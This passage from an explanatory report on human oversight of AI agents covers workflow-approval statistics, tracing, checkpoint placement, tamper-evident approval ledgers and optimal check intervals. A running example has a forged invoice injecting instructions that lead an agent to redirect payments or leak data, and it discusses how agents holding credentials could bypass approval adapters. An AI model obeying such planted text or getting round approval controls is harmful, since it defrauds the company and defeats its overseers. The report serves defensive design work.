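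The program identified the nodes that call a model, act on an external service, apply logic or validation, or put a person in control. It required strong evidence of human control, such as an approval node or the phrase "wait for approval", because a word like "review" may only describe the task. It followed the connections from each model node for up to six hops to see whether the output could reach an external action and which nodes were in between.

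The program found a human control between a model and an external action in 167 workflows (2.78%). In 2,509 workflows (41.80%), it found logic or validation nodes between the two but no human control, and in 1,592 (26.52%) it found neither. Another 1,363 had no path from a model to an external action, and 372 had no model node that the program could trace. Human control was present in 3.9% of the workflows in which a model's output could reach an external action.

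This figure could be too high or too low. A workflow counted as human-gated if any path included an approval, even if others had none. But a person can keep control without an approval node, for example when a workflow saves a reply as a draft for someone to send. Tang and colleagues inspected 200 workflows by hand and report that the program had read their paths correctly. Even if that sample was random, it can't rule out missed approvals in about 1.5% of workflows, which is a lot compared with 2.78%. Public templates are often demonstrations, and companies may add approvals when they adopt them.

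A reader can learn a lot about a single workflow from its file. One template in the study sends a draft to a reviewer through Slack or e-mail. Approval leads to publication, rejection leads to a separate branch, and a timeout sends the matter to a manager. The file therefore shows what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer, without anyone having to wait for that to occur.

A static file can't show whether a branch ever runs, what the model will write, how an outside service will respond, or whether the approver reads the request. Another template in the study tracks invoices. A model extracts the details, code repairs the formatting and looks for duplicates, and the workflow compares the result with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person. The file shows all these steps, but Tang and colleagues point out that the automatic checks mainly catch malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous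 data, and don't establish whether the extracted details match the original invoice. The checks would do even less to establish whether the invoice is genuine.

The method works best when the file fixes the order of the steps. If a node is an agent, the file lists the tools attached to it, but not which of them it will call or in what order. The study counted 3,435 links between agents and tools.

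### Tracing what happens at runtime

Runtime tracing records the order of steps an agent actually follows. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, represents each operation as a "span" with a name, start and end times, and the identifier of its parent operation. Developers add code that records these spans as the agent runs, and an operator receives them as a linked log. OpenTelemetry calls the whole record a trace, whether or not an overseer sees it, and its *Overview* describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the links run in one direction and never form a loop. For the invoice agent, the levels from top to bottom would be the user's request, the agent's run, the tool calls, and the sub-agent's calls.

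The default settings leave out some of the most important evidence. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from April 2026, recommends recording a tool's name but makes its arguments and results opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The default entry for step 6 would therefore name the tool that updates supplier records but omit both account numbers. Prompts and model outputs are also off by default. For production systems with sensitive data, the conventions suggest storing this content elsewhere and keeping only a reference in the span. The account numbers could be stored the same way, under stricter access rules than the rest of the log.

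Each agent also needs a distinct name. Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, groups spans by agent name in its timeline and warns that duplicate or missing names make agents impossible to tell apart. If the sub-agent at step 5 uses the main agent's name, an operator can't easily tell which of them checked the purchase order.

A parent link also gives an investigator limited information about causes. Steps 2, 6 and 8 all have the same parent, the invoice agent's run, and no link connects the invoice opened at step 2 with the account number written at step 6. Step 6 came later, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of 71 works, that order in time doesn't establish that one step depended on another. They distinguish links by origin. The harness can record some links directly, such as which call produced which result. A person or a model has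 to infer others afterwards. The agent may also declare some itself, for example by citing a source, but these declarations are the weakest evidence.

Somebody has to infer the link between the invoice and step 6. An investigator could search for the new account number and find it in both the result of step 2 and the arguments of step 6, provided the operator has set the system to record both. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) builds on the W3C PROV standard, which makes such searches easier by treating data and activities as separate items, so that a piece of data can have its own links. A stronger test is to replay the run in an isolated copy of the system with a different number on the invoice. If step 6 then writes that number, the invoice almost certainly determined the change.

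Tracing can cover only past runs, and only in software that somebody has set up to record them. A later section covers the further difficulties with records that cross company boundaries. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems and found none that reported protecting logs against later alteration, so an auditor also has to trust whoever holds the log.

### Following one action from permission to remedy

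Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose a diagnostic that follows one consequential action through seven stages. The people applying it need the system's documentation and settings, plus the log if the action has already happened. They look for the stage at which the chain breaks. Applied to step 6, it gives the following:

| Stage | Question | Answer for step 6 |
|---|---|---|
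| Permission | Who authorised the action, and within what limits? | The user asked for a payment. Nobody authorised new bank details, but the agent's credentials allow the change. |
| Action | Which change had the consequence? | The new account number |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request, the action and its effect? | The log contains the call but no link to the invoice. |
| Checkpoint | What pauses the workflow before the change, and who can refuse? | Nothing and nobody |
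| Validation | What independent check is there, and can it stop the action? | The sub-agent checked the order but overlooked the account number. |
| Recovery | Who can repair the effect, and by when? | An employee can restore the old number before the next payment, if they know about the change. |
| Contestation | Who can challenge the action, and how? | The real supplier could object, but nobody notifies it. |

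The chain breaks at the first stage, so the easiest remedy may be to remove the agent's permission to edit bank details. Step 6 would then need no checkpoint. This conclusion would have been harder to reach from a list of features, since the company could truthfully claim to have logging, validation and access control.

The result depends on which action the team starts from. If they had started with step 8, they would have found that the user asked for the payment and that the supplier was on file, and they might never have gone back to the changed account. Hazard analysis can help them choose where to start.

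Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public documents on agent systems to see how many of these functions a reader could reconstruct. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation and governance frameworks. Tool mediation (how the agent acts through tools) was clearly visible in 40 documents, and monitoring or traces in 37. Checkpoint placement was clear in only 6, independent validation in 4, recovery in 2, and a way to contest an action in 1.

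The figure for checkpoints is low mostly because the descriptions were vague. A document counted as clear only if it described a pause or review before a consequential action, so a general mention of a human in the loop was not enough. Another 40 documents were rated "partial" on this point, and only 4 "absent".

The study has considerable limits. One person did the main coding, so the study has no measure of agreement between coders. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were detailed enough to analyse, so the sample is not representative. Controls that a company keeps private also won't appear in its public documents, and a complaints procedure is outside the usual scope of a research paper on agent capabilities. The pattern was similar in the 17 other sources, though that is a small group. Traces were clear in 9 of them, checkpoint placement in 1 and recovery in none.

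This evidence suggests that a company mapping a purchased agent from public documents will learn which tools it uses and what it records, but will struggle to find out where it pauses and which actions people can undo. The company will have to ask the vendor or run its own tests to find out. The evidence does not give an estimate of how many deployed agents have checkpoints.

### Agents that choose their steps as they go

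The ten steps of the invoice case describe a single run, and nobody can map the agent's exact path in advance. Given another invoice, the same agent might skip the supplier lookup, ask the supplier a question, or write a short program that does several steps at once.

A team can still map the kinds of action open to the agent, because the harness fixes its tools and permissions. For each kind, such as reading e-mail, editing a supplier record or submitting a payment, the team can work out what it changes, where it will be logged and how long its effect stays reversible. Shi and DiFranzo recommend applying the seven questions to classes of action before deployment, and to individual actions after an event. Their suggested classes include read-only inspection, reversible local edits, external communication and financial transactions. Such classes are safer than a list of tools, because the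 same command-line tool can read a file or delete a database, and a browser click may submit a form with consequences that don't appear in any log entry.

This kind of map leaves out the order of the steps, a serious omission because the theft in the invoice case depends on step 6 coming before step 8. Ten kinds of action allow 90 ordered pairs and 720 sequences of three without repeats, too many for a team to review individually. Hazard analysis reduces the number. A team worried about theft can concentrate on combinations that redirect money and describe them by the data their steps share, such as a payment to an account that changed during the same run. The harness can check for such a payment whatever route the agent takes, as long as it records the arguments and results of the calls.

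Test runs reveal some of the routes an agent takes but easily miss rare ones. If an agent takes a particular route in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 independent tests. A forged invoice probably won't appear unless somebody plants one. The team therefore has to keep comparing the map with real runs and add a row whenever an action fits none of the existing ones. They should also repeat the tests when the company switches models, because the new model may use the same tools in a different order. The rows for kinds of action should mostly still apply, since a payment is equally hard to recover whichever model submitted it.

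## Checks before steps that cannot be undone

The time limits in the last column of the map suggest a simple rule for placing checkpoints: stop the agent immediately before any irreversible step. This is the most common advice on placement, and for the invoice agent it means a pause at step 8, before the payment goes to the bank. The rule depends on four premises:

1. Until the irreversible step, people can still repair the agent's mistakes.
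2. The harness can recognise irreversible steps before they run.
3. There are few enough of them for a person to review each one.
4. The reviewer can see at that point whether something is wrong.

A step is irreversible if it changes or discloses something and nobody can undo the effect with acceptable effort or expense. Rollback undoes an effect by returning a system to its earlier state, for example by restoring an old account number. Where that is impossible, people have to rely on compensation, a later act that makes up for the effect, such as a refund or a correction. Compensation is usually incomplete. For example, sending a corrected e-mail doesn't make anyone forget the first one. One workflow may need both rollback and compensation. Shi and DiFranzo point out that rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public.

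### Whether mistakes stay repairable

People can repair a mistake only if they notice it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, describes "silent failures", in which a wrong action appears to succeed. Nothing alerts the agent or a later check, and the error spreads into the following steps. Step 6 of the invoice case fails silently because the accounting system accepts the forged account number without an error message.

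A change can also become irreversible without any further action by the agent. The supplier record is easy to correct while it exists in one place. But if the accounting system sends its supplier list to a sister company every night, restoring the record will not correct the copy, and the sister company may pay the thief. The deadline for repairing step 6 is then the nightly transfer, which isn't part of the agent's workflow at all. (A later section covers workflows that cross systems with different rules for undoing changes.)

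Some steps are reversible individually but not together. If a company keeps a ledger and one backup, an agent can delete the backup or overwrite the ledger without lasting harm, but whichever it does second destroys the data. Similarly, correcting one record is trivial, but correcting 10,000 after employees have edited some of them may cost more than the company is willing to pay. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. This would help with step 6, where a full repair has to cover the two redirected payments as well as the account number.

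The first premise is therefore safest for work that stays in a draft or isolated copy until somebody approves it, and much weaker for live records that other people and systems already use.

### Recognising irreversible steps in advance

The simplest way to recognise these steps is to label the tools. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their system SpecAgent, which lets a small model read data freely but has a larger model review any action that changes data. They classified most tools as reading or changing data based on the tools' documentation and observed effects. They acknowledge that these classes don't quite match which actions can be undone. A read can leave traces in an outside service, such as access logs, and in most of their tests SpecAgent sends replies to customers without review, although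 nobody can unsend them.

The access log entry left by a read is usually harmless, but a search query can disclose a secret. Suppose the invoice concerns a merger that the company has not announced, and the agent searches the web for the names of both firms. The search changes nothing in the company's systems, so a harness that only distinguishes reads from writes would allow it. Once the search provider has the information, the company can't take it back. A forger could also cause a leak deliberately by hiding an instruction in the invoice for the agent to open a web address with confidential details in it. Tool labels should therefore also record whether a call sends information outside the organisation. Lookups in the company's own database can run freely, while outside requests may need limits on the text they contain.

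In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns against relying on a language model to judge each action in context, because hostile text that the agent has read could influence the model's risk rating. For example, a forged invoice might describe its new account number as a routine update that needs no approval. AWS recommends fixed rules as the final authority, with a model's opinion as an optional input. The rules can combine the type of action and the resource it affects with signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. As a baseline, AWS suggests no approval for reads, one reviewer for low-risk writes, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and external messages. This baseline would stop the invoice agent at each of steps 6 to 9 but allow the web search.

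Fixed labels also fail in the ledger example, because a deletion is reversible only if another copy exists. A rule could check for that copy before each deletion. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests including rollback terms in every tool's specification, which makes sense because a tool's builders usually know its effects better than the people who run the agent. If nobody knows whether an action is reversible, the harness should treat it as irreversible, because a mistake then leads only to an unnecessary approval.

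### How many steps would need a check

Irreversible steps are rare on average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, based on 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public developer interface. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 0.3% of commands were irreversible. Their search covered recursive deletions, forced pushes (which can overwrite a project's shared history) and hard resets (which discard uncommitted changes).

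Both figures probably miss some steps that deserve a check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted only the commands they searched for. Anthropic had its model Claude classify each call separately, which misses any series of calls that can be undone individually but not as a whole. Anthropic also could not tell whether a call was made in a real deployment or a test. Almost half of the calls in its data came from software engineering, where version control makes many edits easy to undo.

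The average is also a poor guide to any particular workflow. Two of the invoice agent's ten steps, the payment and the confirmation e-mail, are irreversible, a share 25 times Anthropic's average. At 100 invoices a day and 30 seconds per approval, checking only the payments would take 50 minutes a day. Checking the e-mails too would bring the total to an hour and 40 minutes, and checking all four state-changing steps would bring it to three hours and 20 minutes. So the premise that irreversible steps are few holds for most agents but can fail for an agent whose job is to make payments.

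### Evidence from checks on state-changing steps

Experiments have mostly tested a broader rule, which is to stop before every state-changing step, reversible or not. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, began by asking which mistakes make an agent fail. They used τ-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and edits records in a database. For each run, they compared the number of state-changing actions with the number in a successful run of the same task:

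deviation = |state-changing actions in this run − state-changing actions in the successful run|

They calculated a similar deviation for all other actions, such as lookups, and used logistic regression to estimate how each type of deviation affected the odds of success. Across three models, each extra or missing state-changing action reduced the odds by 87% to 96% on airline tasks and by 55% to 92% on retail tasks. (These ranges follow the regression results; the paper's introduction swaps the two domains.) For other actions, the reduction was 1% to 19%. On airline tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, one state-changing deviation would lower an 80% chance of success to about 14%, while one deviation in other actions would lower it to about 76%.

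Part of this difference arises because τ-Bench scores runs largely by the final state of the database, so an extra lookup can hardly cause a failure, whereas an extra edit usually does. The deviation measure also leaves out what the actions contain, so a payment of the right amount to the wrong account would count as no deviation.

The researchers then built SABER, which adds a check before each state-changing action. These made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. A second model describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before it acts, and condenses the earlier conversation. The following success rates are for a version of τ-Bench in which the researchers had corrected faulty tasks:

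| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on retail tasks. All three models date from 2025, so current models might gain less.

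It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from asking the user. In a separate test with Qwen3-Thinking on the airline tasks, confirmation alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.7%, and the reminder alone raised it to 68.0%. On retail tasks, success was higher with confirmation alone (80.5%) or the reminder alone (80.8%) than with both (77.7%). The user was also a language model playing the customer, and Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users don't capture the full variability of human feedback. A simulated customer has instructions that state what to request, whereas the employee in the invoice case doesn't know the supplier's true account number.

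SpecAgent provides some evidence on whether additional checks would help. Its small model works until it proposes a state-changing action, which the system holds. A larger model then reads the history and the new steps. It accepts the steps up to the first mistake and corrects that one, or approves the held action if it finds no mistake. On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench, SpecAgent succeeded on 86.0% of airline runs and 87.7% of retail runs, compared with 86.0% and 88.6% for the larger model alone and 80.0% and 80.4% for the small model alone. SpecAgent called the larger model about three times per run, compared with 13 or 14 when that model worked alone.

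On the retail tasks, the researchers also tried reviewing replies to the customer and, separately, reviewing every group of steps, even those with only lookups. Both changes more than tripled the calls to the larger model and lowered the success rate. Success may have fallen because each extra review is another chance to reject a valid step. Checks also couldn't fully make up for a weak agent. On AutomationBench, a set of long business workflows, SpecAgent succeeded on 10.5% of tasks, compared with 15.2% for the larger model alone. SpecAgent's reviewer is a model, so these results offer some guidance on where to place checks but don't show how well people would carry them out.

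Both systems would stop the invoice agent at step 6, because the change to the supplier record is its first state-changing action. A harness that checks only irreversible steps would let it continue to step 8.

### What the reviewer has to see

If the prompt at step 8 shows only the payee and the amount, the reviewer can't see the change made at step 6, and even a careful reviewer would approve the payment. The check then fails even though it comes before the irreversible step.

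Adding the account number would help only slightly, because few people know a supplier's number by heart. The reviewer needs to know where it came from. A better prompt might read:

Before an agent sends a payment, a checkpoint could show the reviewer this message: "Pay €9,000 to this supplier, account ending 4471? The agent changed the account number 40 seconds ago from one ending in 2038. The new number comes from the invoice you are about to pay, but the purchase order lists the old one. Nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier. If you approve, the bank will send the money immediately. If you refuse, the old account number will be restored."

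This prompt shows the exact values the action will use, their sources, and any that changed during the run. It also lists any conflicting evidence or missing checks, and the consequences of either answer. AWS similarly advises giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences. AWS also recommends highlighting the main factors and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it. The agent's reasoning is probably the least useful of these, since it may omit what actually influenced the action.

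The harness should fill in the values from its log, because a model that writes the request, as in SABER, might leave out the account number. The line about the purchase order is harder to produce. The sub-agent overlooked the discrepancy, so the harness would need its own rule for comparing the two numbers. A team that has traced how a payment could reach a thief will know to write that rule.

Even this prompt gives the reviewer only a reason for doubt. To settle the question, they have to call the supplier on a phone number the company had before the invoice arrived. The reviewer therefore needs a way to hold the payment while they make the call.

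The company could also put the checkpoint at step 6, where a reviewer can see the old and new numbers side by side and confirm whether the change is genuine. A check there would protect the two other waiting payments, and payments that other workflows make to the same supplier. Suppliers rarely change banks, so these checks would take little time. Step 6 is therefore the better place for the main check, even though the change is still reversible at that point, and a check at step 8 can be a backup.

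### Making an approval binding

The reviewer's decision protects the company only if the agent then does what the reviewer approved. SABER doesn't guarantee this. After the user answers, the agent produces its next action and the system runs it directly, so it could differ from the action the user confirmed. *Agent-First Tool API* proposes freezing the complete call before the review, which solves this problem. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design that also ties the approval to the evidence, the approval policy and the route the workflow took. The paper points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify any of these.

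Applied to the invoice agent, the design works as follows:

1. At the start of the run, a trusted component fixes which version of the approval policy applies and which past approvals count.
2. The agent prepares the payment. The system collects the evidence that the policy requires, such as the invoice and the account's history, and stores a copy.
3. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the payment. The system adds this decision to a ledger whose earlier entries it never changes, together with digital fingerprints (hashes) of the evidence and the payment order. Any later change to the order would produce a different fingerprint.
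4. The agent asks a component called the commit adapter to make the payment. The adapter compares the payment with the ledger and contacts the bank only if everything matches.

The adapter checks four things. First, the workflow must have received the type of approval that the policy requires for its route. For example, a policy might let a clerk approve payments to long-standing accounts but require a finance manager to approve payments to an account that changed during the run. The harness records the route, so the agent can't misreport it. Second, the reviewer must have decided under the policy version that the system fixed at the start. Third, the payment must be the one the reviewer approved, including any edits they made. Fourth, if the system reused an old approval or applied an automatic rule, it must have met the conditions for doing so.

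All this works only if the adapter alone holds the credential for the bank. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the agent can access the user's credentials, so it could bypass the adapter. They suggest remedies such as short-lived credentials tied to one approved action, network rules that block every other route to the outside service, and sandboxes that keep the credential away from the agent.

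The payment order that the reviewer approves must contain the account number, not only the supplier's name. If the accounting system fills in the number just before payment, the agent could change it after the approval without altering the order, and the fingerprint would still match.

Nobody has yet shown how well the design works in practice. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the part that looks for missing or misplaced approvals on 999 artificial workflow plans, and it classified all of them correctly. They also converted 271,035 past decisions on code, translations and writing suggestions into the ledger's format. In all 252,386 cases with stored content, replaying the record reproduced the right fingerprint. These tests show that the records are feasible, but not that the adapter would withstand an agent that tries to bypass it. The design also can't correct a bad decision, so if the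 reviewer approves the forged invoice, the payment will pass every check.

### Old approvals, time-outs and resuming

An approval can become out of date before the agent acts on it. Suppose a reviewer approves a payment on Friday for Monday, and a colleague pays the same invoice by hand in between. The payment order hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches. Guarded Commits fixes the approval policy and the ledger, but not the data in other systems. A safer adapter would also recheck the facts behind the approval immediately before paying, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid, and return the payment to the reviewer if any had changed.

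Reusing approvals for later actions saves work but creates a similar risk. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each approval is revocable and limited to a specific command, resource or set of parameters. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type. Guarded Commits allows reuse only with the same policy version, a matching context and proof that the original reviewer still has the necessary authority. The system also writes a new ledger record for each reuse.

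In the past decisions that Bindschaedler and colleagues examined, reusing earlier decisions on matching material would have avoided 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72.0% of decisions on writing suggestions. But the reused decision differed from the one a person had actually made in about a third of the avoided translation reviews and 38% of the avoided decisions on writing suggestions. These differences suggest that an earlier approval is weak evidence of what a reviewer would decide now, though they aren't necessarily errors, since editors can reasonably make different choices about the same sentence. Reuse is even harder to justify for payments, because approving one invoice gives almost no evidence about whether the next is genuine.

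Reviewers may also fail to answer. AWS lists approval workflows without time-outs as a common mistake, because the agent then waits indefinitely. When time runs out, the system can ask a second reviewer, escalate to a manager or apply a safe default, usually blocking the action.

Blocking can leave a workflow half finished, however. If the reviewer refuses or nobody answers at step 8, the payment stops, but the forged account number is still in the supplier record and the next payment will use it. The harness should then roll back step 6, or at least tell someone that the change is still in place. For some actions, delay is the greater danger. An agent that asks to lock a hacked account on Friday evening can't wait until Monday, so the default when nobody answers has to depend on the action.

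To resume after a pause, the system has to match the reviewer's answer to the right action. In AWS's workflow service, the paused workflow issues a token, and an approval application returns the token with the reviewer's decision. A long wait can also end the session. AWS's agent runtime, for example, does this after 15 minutes if the wait prevents it from responding to health checks.

Lost replies are more serious when money is involved, because an agent that retries after the bank's confirmation is lost could pay twice. Guarded Commits derives an identifier from the approval record and sends it with every attempt, so the receiving system can recognise a repeat. This works only if the bank supports such identifiers. If an action has gone through but the ledger has no record of it, the workflow blocks further actions on the same target or asks for a new review.

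### Law and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the sections that include Article 14. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope reports that the obligations for high-risk systems embedded in products will apply from 2 August 2028.

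Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop a system and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is of little use once a bank has completed a transfer, and the article contains no general rule that an agent must pause before irreversible steps. The article probably wouldn't cover an invoice agent anyway, because it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

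Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

Principle 10 of the non-binding 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends human decisions at defined points that reflect an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also allows organisations to relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Relaxing them is reasonable when the main concern is ordinary mistakes, but risky when it is rare attacks, because an agent's record of paying 500 genuine invoices correctly is little evidence of how it will handle a forged one.

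Singapore's IMDA framework, also voluntary, is more specific. It advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundaries that users set. Step 8 is clearly irreversible. Step 6 would need approval only if the company treats a change of bank details as a high-stakes decision, or if a user has asked the agent to stop there.

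## How often to check

A checkpoint before the payment protects the money, but an agent may do a lot of work before it reaches a step like that. A coding agent might run 200 commands before it proposes a change for approval, and if it misread the request at the third command, most of the later work is wasted. More frequent checks would catch the mistake sooner but take more of a person's time. Each unchecked step also adds to the work that an error can spoil, so two recent models define the best schedule as the one with the lowest expected total of effort spent on checks and work lost to errors.

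### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all N steps right is p^N. At 95% per step, an agent completes 16 steps without error only 44% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing without error falls below half at 69 steps.

Real agents' success rates match this formula only loosely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested it on 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. A likely reason is that agents tend to stick with a wrong hypothesis. The average over all ten models, however, fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%.

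*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes, and that prompting it to verify its work doesn't fully fix this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites an example of more abrupt failure. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that abruptly went wrong and rarely recovered.

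When to check depends more on where the first error occurs than on how many follow. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the origin to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 59% of those 88 runs, the model placed the origin within one step of the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive. When the two differed, the model's placement was usually earlier. If errors typically start this early, a check at the end finds them after the agent has built most of its work on them.

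### A fixed interval between checks

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best interval for a simple case. An agent has n steps to complete, and a reviewer checks its work every k steps. If a stretch contains an error, the agent discards the whole stretch, returns to the last accepted state and tries again. The expected cost is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − e)^(−k)

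Here e is the probability that a step goes wrong, and c is the time a check takes divided by the time a step takes. If a step takes 10 seconds and a check takes 40, c is 4.

The first factor, n/k, is the number of stretches. The second, k + c, is the work in one attempt at a stretch, counting both the k steps and the check. The last is the average number of attempts per stretch, because all k steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^k, and anything that succeeds with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average.

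In this example, a workflow has 16 steps, each step has a 5% chance of error, and a check takes as much work as four steps. Checking every four steps divides the workflow into four stretches. Each attempt at a stretch takes 8 units of work, where one step is one unit, and each stretch needs 1.23 attempts on average, so the total is about 39 units. The total is about 84 units with a check after every step, 36 with a check every eight steps, and 45 with a single check at the end.

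To find the optimum, Zhao and colleagues take the logarithm of the cost per step, which is ln(1 + c/k) + βk, where β = −ln(1 − e). The first term falls as k grows, because there are fewer checks. The second rises, because each error spoils more work. The sum is lowest where k² + ck = c/β, which gives

k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

When errors are rare and checks take little work, this is roughly √(c/e). In the example, the approximation gives 8.9 and the exact formula gives 7.1. The curve is fairly flat around the optimum, so checking every four steps takes only 9% more work than checking every eight. Checking every step takes more than twice as much.

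The square root comes from older work on computer failures. In 1974, J. W. Young calculated how often a long computation should save its state to limit the work lost in a crash. His formula for the time between saves is √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). The 2 is there because a crash is noticed immediately, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. An agent's error can go unnoticed until the next check, so the whole interval's work is lost and the formula for checks omits the 2.

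Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on numbers of up to 16 digits. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong in calibration runs. A program then checked each stretch of steps, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Total work was lowest with a check every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, as the formula had predicted. When a check counted as one step, the formula predicted that checking every four steps would take 24.4 steps of work, and the measured total was 24.2. The match when a check counted as 16 steps is weaker evidence, since the formula gives almost the same total for intervals of 8 and 16 steps (71.7 and 71.5). The model finished 51 of 100 chains correctly without any checks, and 99 of 100 chains from a new set with a check every four steps.

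### When longer stretches take longer to review

The program in these tests could check sixteen steps with as little effort as one because it calculated the right answer directly, but a person has to read every step. Zhao and colleagues show that if the effort of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, it is best to check after every step. If no steps have to be repeated, the total amount of reading is the same at any interval, so longer intervals save no effort, and each error spoils more work.

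Many checks have both a fixed cost, v, and a cost per step, w. The earlier formula for k* still holds for these checks, with c replaced by v/(1 + w). The following table applies the three kinds of cost to the 16-step example, with values set so that a check on eight steps always costs 4.

| Steps between checks | Total if each check costs 4 | Total if each check costs 0.5 per step | Total if each check costs 2 plus 0.25 per step |
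|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 | 25.3 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 26.6 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 29.5 | 34.4 |
| 8 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| 16 | 45.4 | 54.5 | 50.0 |

Human review probably takes a fixed amount of time per check, plus an amount that grows with the number of steps being reviewed. At every check, reviewers have to put down their other work, remember what the task was and open the right screen. They then have to read, which takes longer when there are more steps to cover. Total review time is nearly fixed for someone who looks only at a finished draft, and nearly proportional to the number of steps for someone who reads every tool call.

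There is some evidence that the time a check takes is partly fixed and partly grows with the number of steps it covers. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, described below, people spent 38% less time on each check when they also checked at intermediate points than when they checked only at the end. If the time were proportional to the number of steps, even one extra check halfway through would have cut it by about 50%. The comparison is rough because errors led to additional checks in both conditions.

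The effort each check takes can also depend on everything the agent has produced so far, for example when an editor rereads the whole draft each time. Luo and Ding (*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, 2026) prove that under this assumption the gaps between a fixed number of checks should never shrink as the work proceeds, so checks tend to cluster near the start. If reviewing takes almost no effort, the best gaps are nearly equal.

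Luo and Ding tested schedules of three checks over ten stages, with language models as the agent, the reviewer and the judge. For web pages, checks after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave a mean quality score of 7.74 out of 10. Checks after stages 2, 5 and 8 scored 7.56, checks after 7, 8 and 9 scored 6.58, and no checks scored 4.36. With only ten pages, the difference between the top two scores could easily be chance. When the agent wrote the related-work sections of research papers, all five schedules scored between 4.86 and 5.06. The case for early checks therefore rests largely on their lower cost, which is partly built into the study because it measured cost by the draft's length or the stage number at each check.

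### Choosing each checkpoint separately

Checking at fixed intervals treats all steps alike, but an agent may be reliable at reading files and poor at filling in forms. Zhou and colleagues developed a model for placing each checkpoint separately, based on how the eight people in their first study dealt with errors. Across 40 trials, the participants always began by checking the final result. In 35 trials they went back through the history to find the first wrong step, and in 33 they corrected something. The agent then usually redid the work from that step onward. The researchers call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said that even when they could interrupt the agent, they were unsure when to look.

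The model calculates the expected time a task will take from any point. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i and will next look after step j. The expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(all steps from i+1 to j are right) × T*(j) + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(the first error is at m) × [diagnose steps i+1 to m + redo steps m to j + T*(m−1)]

T*(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) over all later steps j. The person always spends time on the confirmation. If the work is right, they continue from j. If it is wrong, they read forward from the last verified step until they find the error, wait for the agent to redo the work, and continue from the step before the error. The formula leaves out the time for the first run of each step and for writing corrections, since neither affects where the checks should go.

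The calculation works backwards from the final check, because nothing remains to be done after it. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

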